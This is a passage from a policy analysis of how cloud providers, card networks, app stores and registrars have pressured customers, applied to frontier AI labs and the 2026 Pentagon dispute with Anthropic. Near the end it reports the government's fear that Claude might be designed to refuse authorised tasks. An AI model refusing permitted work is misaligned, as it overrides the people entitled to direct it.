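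The providers had very little revenue at stake in any of these cases. The two customers that lost all their hosting were small. The Israeli defence ministry was a more important customer, and Microsoft cut only a small part of what the ministry bought. The cases therefore fit the prediction that a provider acts when *G* exceeds *K*, but they can't show what would happen if *K* were in the billions.

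These cases also offer little evidence of leverage in the strict sense, which requires the customer to change its conduct. WikiLeaks went on publishing, and Unit 8200 reportedly looked for another cloud for its archive. Parler may have improved its moderation under pressure. Matze said he had told Amazon before the suspension that Parler would start screening posts with AI, but Amazon suspended the account anyway. Amazon and Microsoft mostly got an unwanted activity off their own machines, which protects a provider's reputation and may satisfy its staff. But someone worried about a dangerous AI model would need the lab to stop running it altogether.

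Lawfare concludes more hopefully from the Unit 8200 case that private companies can now use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance. The case does show that a provider will confront a powerful, state-backed customer. It is probably the best precedent for a campaign to influence a lab through its cloud company, because journalists and employees got a result without a regulator's help. But Microsoft could satisfy its own terms of service by closing a few subscriptions. A demand to delay a frontier model might threaten a lab's main source of income, and the lab would resist it much harder.

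A slow response would be another problem. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a lab has released a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If the provider takes as long to act as Microsoft did, the model will have been available for at least seven weeks before the provider cuts the lab off, and the lab can copy the weights to another company's machines in a few minutes.

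### Did outcry always come first?

WikiLeaks, Parler and Unit 8200 all drew publicity before cloud companies cut them off. The order is unclear for NSO, because Amazon might have acted on Amnesty's private warning in May.

Even where publicity came first, it may not have been the whole cause. The attack on the Capitol embarrassed Amazon, but it also gave it much stronger evidence that violent posts could lead to violence. Amazon had objected to those posts since November, before most of its critics were paying attention. The outcry arguably led Amazon to go from complaining to suspending service. Venkat Balasubramani, who wrote part of the post on Goldman's blog, thought current events and public relations had obviously spurred the decision, given how inconsistently platforms enforce such policies.

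The post ends with an older example of a provider that enforced its rules only under public scrutiny. About 20 years earlier, AT&T had a secret contract in which it agreed to overlook a spammer's breaches of its acceptable use policy. AT&T took the spammer offline after the contract became public.

Public outcry often produces nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to Google, Amazon and Microsoft about their work for Israel. Google did not reply in substance, and Amazon did not acknowledge the letter. A table of cutoffs leaves out failed campaigns, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate how likely the next campaign is to succeed.

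### Threats that never became public

The table is also biased toward cutoffs that became public. People hear about a cutoff when a website goes offline or a journalist writes about it, but seldom about a customer that complied after a private warning. If most threats worked, the public record would consist mainly of the cases in which they failed.

Amazon gave Parler such warnings, and they stayed private for about seven weeks. After the attack on the Capitol, BuzzFeed News obtained the suspension notice, which mentioned the warnings, and Amazon then described them in court. If Parler had hired more moderators in December 2020, the warnings would probably still be secret, and Amazon would have changed a customer's conduct without the public knowing. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had approved some of Israel's requests for emergency help after 7 October 2023 and refused others. The refusals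 had stayed private for well over a year, and Microsoft has not described what it refused.

How much can one infer from silence about the labs? Let *n* be the number of private threats that providers have made to labs over safety, and *q* the chance that any one of them becomes public. If leaks are independent, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one threat becomes public, is 5%. If providers had made 50 such threats, the chance of hearing about none would be about 8%. With 10 threats it would be about 60%, and with 2 it would be about 90%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent threats but almost no evidence against one or two.

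The 5% is a guess. It may be too high, because contracts between labs and providers usually bind both sides to secrecy, and a lab that gives way has no reason to sue. But former employees of frontier labs have spoken publicly about safety disputes, as Daniel Kokotajlo did about Microsoft's tests in India, and journalists follow the labs far more closely than they followed Parler before 2021, so 5% may instead be too low. If *q* were 20%, the chance of hearing nothing about 10 threats would fall to 11%.

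A private threat also has to be believable, and carrying it out would lose the provider just as much rent as carrying out a public one. Secrecy spares the provider some embarrassment if it backs down, but it also prevents the public anger that gave Amazon and Microsoft much of their reason to act.

### No cutoff of a frontier lab

None of the four customers was a frontier lab. The labs' known disputes with their providers have ended in new contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated repeatedly. Musk spoke of taking back SpaceX's compute, and a few months later Anthropic leased more of it.

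A provider could hardly hide a complete cutoff of OpenAI or Anthropic, because millions of people would notice the products failing or slowing down. It could more easily hide a partial one, for instance by reclaiming a few thousand chips and blaming a technical fault. So small cutoffs could have happened without the public knowing.

Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 suggests a measure against a lab that a cloud company might more easily afford. Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers. If it thought a new model was unsafe, and its contract allowed it, Amazon could refuse to offer that model while continuing to supply Anthropic's training clusters. It would lose the income from one product and keep the rest of the relationship. Anthropic could still sell the model directly or through another cloud, but it would have to explain to customers why Amazon had refused it.

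## Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars as private regulators

If Amazon refused to sell one of Anthropic's models, it would make it harder for the lab to reach some customers but wouldn't affect the lab's chips. Card networks, app stores and domain registrars also control access to customers, and all three have cut off companies and websites over their conduct. They usually lose very little money when they do this, which makes them a useful comparison with cloud companies.

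Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) gives a general theory of this power. A few large internet companies supply services that nearly every website needs, so anyone who can get those companies to act can reach websites that courts and police cannot. Tusikov studied the sale of counterfeit goods and describes chokepoints over a site's revenue, access to the site, and online marketplaces. According to an article in Live Encounters, trademark owners ask payment companies to close a counterfeiter's merchant account and registrars to cancel its domain name.

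Tusikov's thesis, also called *Chokepoints*, examines eight agreements in which companies such as Google and PayPal adopted "voluntary" best practices against counterfeiters. She calls "voluntary" a "deliberate misnomer" because government officials used varying degrees of coercion to get the companies to agree. On her account, a private gatekeeper may be carrying out a government policy that isn't backed by any law.

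### How the gatekeepers work

When a customer pays an online shop by card, the payment passes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the shop's bank, called the acquirer. Many shops deal only with a processor such as Stripe, which deals with the acquirer for them. The network writes rules for the banks and can fine an acquirer whose shops break them, so the acquirer puts the same rules into its contracts with shops. Mastercard forbids illegal sales and sales it thinks could damage its reputation. An acquirer that drops a shop for a serious violation adds it to a shared list, which other acquirers check before accepting a new shop.

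Apple reviews each app and each update before it appears in the App Store. It can reject the update, remove the app or close the developer's account. Most iPhone users have no other way to install an app, although the EU has forced Apple to allow rival stores there. Google runs a similar review for Android phones, whose owners can more easily install apps from elsewhere. A removed app usually stays on phones that already have it, but the developer can no longer update it through the store.

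A domain registrar such as GoDaddy sells the use of a name like example.com. It can suspend the name, so browsers can no longer find the site, or tell the customer to move the name to another registrar. Neither step affects the site's servers or data.

### Cutting off payments

PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, within days after Amazon stopped hosting it. PayPal said WikiLeaks had broken its rule against encouraging illegal activity. WikiLeaks replaced Amazon in less than a day, but the loss of card payments lasted years. In October 2011 its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. WikiLeaks suspended publishing for a time to raise money, but it never agreed to stop publishing secret documents. It accepted donations in Bitcoin, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to handle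 donations again.

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published a column about videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, and Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Pornhub banned uploads by unverified users on 8 December, but both networks still stopped processing payments to the site on 10 December. On 14 December Pornhub removed millions of videos that unverified users had already posted. *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, an article from the technology news site 404 Media, mentions the cutoff as one of several cases in which payment companies have refused to serve the sex industry.

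Pornhub still had its advertising revenue. In July 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Visa over the site's videos to go ahead, and within a week Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments for advertising sold by Pornhub's owner. The risk of liability gave the networks a reason to act that they had lacked in 2020, much as Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers would predict.

The games stores Steam and itch.io gave in to pressure over adult games without losing card payments. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam adopted a rule against games that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of titles. On 24 July itch.io hid all its adult games from search, saying it had to act quickly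 to protect its ability to take payments. It began restoring the free games about a week later.

Mastercard then denied that it had reviewed any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly, and that processors and banks had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. Both statements could be true, because a bank afraid of breaking a vague rule can demand more than the network would have, and the shop has nobody to ask what the rule means.

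#### Civitai, cut off twice

Civitai is a website where people share AI models and use them to generate images. It lost a compute provider and later a card processor, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two losses.

OctoML, which ran computing for Civitai, ended the relationship in December 2023 after 404 Media reported that people were using the site to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes safeguards that both companies introduced before they split. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another cloud provider. It evidently found one, since it was still generating images in 2025.

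The payment dispute led Civitai to make larger changes in the spring of 2025. It banned several kinds of sexual content and images of self-harm, and stopped people earning money from images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The card processor left anyway. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the processor had left a day early and without warning, and promised to offer payment by cryptocurrency and bank transfer within a week.

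That same week, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site blamed new laws as well as payment companies. The ban is therefore weaker evidence of the processor's power, but a cutoff and the prospect of legal trouble together made an AI company give up a popular product.

In October 2025, Civitai announced Civitai Green, a separate site that accepted cards but excluded adult content, which the main site continued to allow (Civitai 2025). A rival, Tensor.Art, had meanwhile "temporarily" restricted pornography and images of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

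### Apple's threat to Grok

Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores in January 2021, the same weekend that Parler lost its hosting. Apple had first given it 24 hours to produce a moderation plan. Parler later satisfied Apple by hiding more of the hateful posts, but only in its iPhone app, which returned to the App Store that May. Users of its website could still choose to see many of the same posts. Google readmitted the app in September 2022.

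Five years later Apple threatened a frontier lab. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), to undress people in photographs, including children. On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X had dealt with its violations (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off*, 2026). *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, calls the material disturbing and likely illegal.

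By then, X had limited the images that non-paying users could request in replies to posts, but MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) notes that paying users still had the tools. The senators argued that the apps plainly broke Apple's guidelines. AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store* cites Apple's rule against content that is offensive "or just plain creepy".

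Apple kept both X and Grok in its store but privately threatened to remove Grok. The threat became public after three months in which Apple seemed to have done nothing. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple's letter to the senators, which NBC News had obtained. Apple wrote that X had substantially fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected a new version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app unless the developer made further changes. Apple approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

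Of the known cases, this one comes closest to meeting the standard of proof set out earlier for compute. A private supplier told a frontier lab to change a safeguard on its AI, threatened a consequence if it didn't, and accepted the result only after the lab made changes. The threat also stayed secret for months, which supports the suspicion that successful threats often go unreported.

The letter is Apple's own account, written to defend itself against senators who accused it of inaction. xAI was also under pressure from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations, so some of the changes might have happened without Apple. The harmful pictures were public, so Apple could see the problem without access to xAI's tests or training data.

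### Losing a domain name

On 12 August 2017 a white supremacist drove his car into a crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, published an article insulting her. GoDaddy, the site's domain registrar, gave it 24 hours to move to another provider. The site moved its registration to Google on 14 August, and Google cancelled it the same day. Several more registrars dropped the site over the following months. It stayed available through Tor, which does not depend on ordinary domain names, and kept registering new names on the open web.

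Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had an easier time. On 27 October 2018, a man who had just posted on Gab murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. GoDaddy gave Gab 24 hours to move its domain name to another registrar, and Gab's hosting and payment companies also stopped serving it. Gab was back online by 4 November with a new host and a smaller registrar, Epik.

### Who changed their rules

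| Target and gatekeeper | Did the target change its rules? | Did it find a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, payment companies (2010) | No | Partly, through Bitcoin and later an Icelandic card processor |
| Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard (2020) | Yes | Partly, through advertising, until the networks suspended that too |
| Steam, processors and banks (2025) | Yes | It kept card payments |
| itch.io, processors (2025) | Yes, then partly reversed | It kept some payment services |
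| Civitai, card processor (2025) | Yes, but the processor still left | Planned cryptocurrency and bank transfers; later opened a second site that took cards |
| Parler, Apple (2021) | Yes, in its iPhone app | It still had a website |
| Grok, Apple (2026) | Yes, by Apple's account | It stayed in the store |
| Daily Stormer, registrars (2017) | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| Gab, GoDaddy (2018) | No | Yes, in about a week |

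The senators' demand for Grok's immediate removal also failed because Apple declined. Apple instead made a milder threat and got some of what the senators wanted.

Payment companies and Apple usually got their targets to change their rules, while sites dropped by a registrar mostly moved to another one. This is partly because the targets had different amounts to lose by complying. Steam can drop a few hundred games and remain profitable, but publishing hatred was the Daily Stormer's purpose. In the bargaining test, the cost of complying, *C*, was therefore small for Steam and close to total for the Daily Stormer. WikiLeaks fits the same explanation, because it did not give in even though the payment companies hurt it badly.

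A frontier lab is a commercial company, which suggests it would bargain as Steam did. But the size of the demand also matters, because a lab would lose far less by filtering sexual images than by withholding its best model.

### Why card networks often succeed

A shop that loses its payment processor can look for another. WishTender, a gift site used by dominatrixes, announced a new payment partner when it announced that Stripe had dropped it, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Processors that specialize in high-risk businesses will often take such customers for a higher fee. But almost every processor in the West depends on Visa and Mastercard, so switching processors is unlikely to help a shop that breaks a card network's rules.

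Uniform rules also keep banks from losing customers to less demanding competitors, a risk that weakens cloud companies when they deal with labs. After the Pornhub case, Mastercard required all banks serving adult websites to certify that the sites checked the age and identity of everyone shown and reviewed material before publishing it, so no bank could win customers by offering Mastercard payments without those checks.

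Merchants are also tiny beside the networks. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, Judge Richard Posner (2015) compares the classified advertising site Backpage, which took in $135 million in 2014, with Visa and Mastercard, which together had net revenue of more than $22 billion. If the two companies kept 0.3% of all Backpage's revenue, they would have earned about $400,000 a year from it, and not every advertiser paid by card. Posner contrasts the loss of this income with the possible cost of lawsuits, prosecution and bad publicity. He adds that the companies might have resisted if Backpage had supplied a very large part of their income.

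Posner's reasoning is equivalent to the bargaining test. The networks dropped Backpage because *G* was much larger than *K*. SpaceX and CoreWeave are in the opposite position with their largest tenants and would need a far stronger reason to cut one off.

### Power without a hearing

The EFF, writing about the Backpage case, says payment companies and internet intermediaries hold "positions of tremendous power" over what people can say online. A card network can close a lawful site without giving its owner a hearing or publishing its reasons. Bannerman (2019), reviewing Tusikov's book, counts companies such as Google and PayPal among the leading threats to social justice. Sex workers are a common example of people excluded from payment services. 404 Media quotes a complaint that exclusion from Stripe pushes them to services that take much more of their income, and reports that the American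 Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard for discrimination.

These cutoffs also tend to be broader than the complaints behind them. Only one of Backpage's eleven categories was for adult advertisements, but Visa and Mastercard stopped payments for all eleven. The campaign against games about rape and incest led itch.io to hide all its adult games, including many that nobody had complained about. A gatekeeper saves money by cutting off a whole category instead of judging each item.

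Defenders of private regulation can point to Pornhub, which deleted millions of unverified videos within four days of losing card payments, after victims had spent years asking it to remove videos of their abuse. Few regulators could have acted so quickly. Critics object that card networks can act just as quickly against targets that have done nothing wrong, and that the public cannot vote a card network out.

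A card network or app store would find it harder to choose a standard for AI than for videos of child abuse, which most people agree a website should not host. Experts disagree about which tests a frontier model needs and what result should stop its release, so the company would have to pick a side or adopt a government's rule.

### Officials who lean on gatekeepers

Constitutional limits apply mainly to governments. Apple or Visa may drop a customer for its own reasons, subject to contract and other laws, but US officials may not threaten a company to suppress someone else's speech.

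#### The sheriff's letter

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop Backpage's adult advertisements. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. His department had no authority over Visa or Mastercard, but on 29 June 2015 he wrote to both companies, told them to "cease and desist" from serving sites like Backpage, and mentioned the federal money-laundering law.

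Mastercard cut ties with Backpage almost immediately after Sheriff Dart's letter, and Visa followed. Two days after sending it, Dart's office announced that his demand "compels" the companies to do so. Visa later swore that it had never felt threatened, but one of its employees had written to another that the messages from the sheriff's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

Backpage made its adult advertisements free and sued. The trial judge accepted that the letter could be read as a threat, but thought the card companies might have left because they disliked the business. Posner and two colleagues disagreed on 30 November. Posner wrote that the companies had known for years what Backpage sold and had acted only when an official threatened them. He also warned that the trial judge's reasoning would give officials a foolproof way to coerce companies, since a company that gives in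 to a threat would rather say it acted on principle.

The court ordered Dart to stop threatening payment companies and to send them a copy of the order, but it did not order Visa or Mastercard to serve Backpage again. An official can therefore lose in court and still get the cutoff he wanted if the companies choose not to resume service.

#### The insurance regulator

The Supreme Court took up the same problem in a case that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest US gun-rights group, brought against Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. The NRA alleged that in February 2018, shortly after a school shooting in Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. In April, Vullo sent letters urging banks and insurers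 to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not do anything that a reasonable company would take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts consider the official's authority, her words and how the company reacted. A promise of leniency can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. Some of the insurance had been illegal, but that did not excuse using the law to punish speech.

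The court also explained that the method works because an intermediary usually cares less about the message than the speaker does, so it is less willing to anger a regulator.

The NRA got little from its victory. The federal appeals court in New York held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal on 23 February 2026, eight years after the meeting with Lloyd's. Officials who do the same now will find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

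#### Apps that track immigration officers

The ruling has not stopped officials from pressuring private companies. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the government had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting where immigration officers were, "and Apple did so". The *Amended Complaint* (2026) in the developer's lawsuit treats her statement as an admission of coercion. In *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, Calvert (2026) considered another such suit inevitable after the *Vullo* ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* lists the case as ongoing.

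A related case in Chicago has moved faster. Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026) reports a ruling that the government had probably coerced Apple over a similar app and Facebook over a group for sharing sightings of immigration officers. In May 2026 the judge ordered officials to notify both companies of an injunction against the government, much as Posner had ordered Dart to notify Visa and Mastercard.

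A frontier lab could use these precedents against an official who quietly told its suppliers to drop the lab because of something it had said. They would help less if the official wanted the lab to run a safety test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in her separate opinion in *Vullo* that coercing a company does not by itself violate the First Amendment, and that a court must also find harm to someone's protected speech. Demanding that a lab test whether its model can help make a virus looks more like regulating a dangerous product, though the lab might argue that the model's answers are speech.

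### How they compare with compute providers

The table applies the four conditions for leverage to each gatekeeper.

| Gatekeeper | What can it see? | Does it have a right to act? | What does acting cost it? | How easily can the target replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | Public websites and sales | Yes, under broad rules that banks enforce | Usually almost nothing | With difficulty; bank transfers and cryptocurrency lose many customers |
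| App stores | Each version of the app, and whatever a user can see | Yes, under broad guidelines | Little for most apps, more for very popular ones | Hardly at all on most iPhones, though a website may do |
| Registrars | Public websites | Usually, under their terms of service | Typically a few dollars a year | Easily, within days |
| Compute providers | The amount of computing, but seldom its content | It varies; CoreWeave cannot end OpenAI's contract over misuse | Possibly billions of dollars for a frontier lab | With difficulty during a chip shortage, and seldom within weeks |

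Apple and the card networks can judge a finished product by examining it. A compute provider may know about a model months earlier, during training, but learns much less about what the model does. Apple could ask a chatbot for instructions on making a weapon before approving it, but could not find out whether the lab had a more dangerous model that only lab staff used.

### Could they move a lab that sells to businesses?

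xAI sells Grok directly to the public, so losing the App Store would have hurt it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Their software usually sends requests straight to the lab's servers or buys access through a cloud company, and large customers pay by invoice. Neither route needs an iPhone app or a credit card.

Suppose a lab takes in $5 billion a month. Large customers pay $4 billion by invoice or through cloud companies. Individuals and small firms pay $750 million by card on the lab's website and $250 million through its iPhone app. Two cutoffs, each lasting three months, would then have quite different effects:

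- Apple removes the app, and the lab loses half the money it would have earned there. It loses $375 million, or 2.5% of its revenue for the quarter.
- Visa and Mastercard both stop serving the lab's website, and half the money paid there disappears because customers cannot or will not pay another way. It loses about $1.1 billion, or 7.5%.

These sums are too small to force a lab to abandon a major model, but they could be enough to win a cheaper concession. If a month's delay for outside testing costs $60 million, as in the earlier example, the lab should accept the delay when refusing raises the chance of removal from the App Store by more than 16 percentage points. For the card cutoff, the threshold is about 5 points.

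The gatekeepers could also afford to cut off a lab. At 0.3% of each payment, the card networks would lose about $2.3 million a month between them. Apple would lose up to $75 million a month if it took a 30% commission, out of total revenue of more than $400 billion a year. SpaceX, by contrast, would lose $3.1 billion a month if the machines it rents to Anthropic sat idle. Card networks and app stores can therefore credibly threaten a frontier lab, though the threat is modest if the lab sells mainly to businesses.

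Payment networks and app stores have less reason to press a frontier lab over safety testing than over what it sells. Card network rules cover what merchants sell and how those sales affect the network's brand, and there is no known case of a network pressing a frontier lab about dangerous capabilities. Google also has a conflict of interest, because the Android app store and Google DeepMind have the same parent. If Google removed a rival's chatbot for being unsafe, the rival would accuse it of protecting Gemini.

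A registrar could cause more immediate trouble for a lab that sells to businesses, since customers' software finds the lab's servers by domain name. Suspending the name could break thousands of products within hours. But the lab could give customers a new address the same day and switch registrars, and customers who bought access through Amazon or Microsoft might notice nothing.

A lab could also satisfy a gatekeeper without changing much of its business. Parler hid some posts from iPhone users but still showed them on its website, and Civitai opened a cleaner site for customers who wanted to pay by card. A lab could likewise add a filter to its iPhone app and keep selling the unfiltered model to companies.

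## Two US government moves against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic could hardly have survived losing Amazon and Google, which owned most of the compute it used at the start of 2026. On 27 February, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order that, read literally, would have made both companies stop dealing with Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent an order to Anthropic itself. Because the two moves came less than four months apart, they allow an unusually close comparison between pressing a lab through its suppliers and pressing it directly.

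### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

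In this dispute, Anthropic was the supplier trying to restrain a powerful customer, and it had much the same difficulties as a cloud company trying to restrain a lab. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It had only a contract, and the department could use other AI companies instead.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

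Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

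Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### Why the order threatened Anthropic's compute

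As a customer, the Pentagon had little power over Anthropic. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 12 hours by the third quarter of 2026. The ban on commercial activity was much more dangerous because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military.

Renting chips to Anthropic is commercial activity, and so is reselling its models or buying its shares. If Amazon and Google had taken Hegseth's statement literally, each would have had to choose between doing business with Anthropic and with the Pentagon. Anthropic could not easily have moved elsewhere, since Oracle and SpaceX are military contractors too.

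No statute gave Hegseth this power. He invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive "covered systems", such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops. The Secretary can do this when an adversary might sabotage such a system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. The Secretary can also keep the supplier's products out of what contractors provide for those systems, but not out of equipment that a contractor buys incidentally.

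If Amazon used Claude in a system it runs for military intelligence, the department could use § 3252 to require Amazon to remove Claude from that system, but not to stop Amazon from offering Claude to a hospital or renting chips to Anthropic for training.

In *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a client alert from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher dated 2 March, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) concluded that Hegseth's ban appeared to exceed the statute and that designating an American company was apparently unprecedented. They also warned that the department could enforce the ban informally. Lin explained that the department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly stop giving work to a company that kept doing business with Anthropic. The company might never learn why it had lost a contract, and would find it hard to sue.

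### The formal notice and the clouds' response

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March, and it was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it applied only when customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. A memorandum the next day gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

Microsoft responded first. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, the company's lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Department of War, and that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon took the same position on 6 March. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), from The Hill, quotes Google as saying it understood that the determination "does not preclude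 us from working with Anthropic" on non-defence projects.

These statements mainly concerned the cloud companies' resale of Claude. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the services involved, including Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic's supply deals with Google and Amazon in April and with SpaceX in May are better evidence that military contractors would still rent it compute.

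The three cloud providers had good reasons to adopt the narrow reading. Amazon and Google owned shares in Anthropic and earned rent from it, and Anthropic might have sued them for breach of contract if they had cut it off over a post on X that no statute supported. The narrow reading let the providers keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. Because they never had to choose, their conduct is weak evidence of which customer they would have kept.

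Some of Anthropic's customers were more frightened than the companies that rent it compute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures stood. A customer can replace Claude with another model fairly cheaply, while Amazon would have had to write off a large part of its AI business if it had dropped Anthropic.

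### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made two designations, one under § 3252 and the other under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges to the two go to different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco (§ 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban) | Washington (§ 4713) |
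|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Lin blocks all three measures for the time being | – |
| 8 April | – | Appeals court declines to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | – |
| 25 September | – | Appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The government conceded in court that the ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin rejected that argument because Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban and his lawyers refused to accept an order against it. She called the ban a "secondary boycott", which punishes third parties for dealing with the target. She also cited the *Vullo* ruling on officials who press companies to cut ties with someone over that person's speech.

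Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the department's four-page justification, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the document and said in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

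The government argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter the next version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that the department tests each new model before using it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

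The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court also said Anthropic had not shown that the designation had chilled its speech during the case, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

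Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

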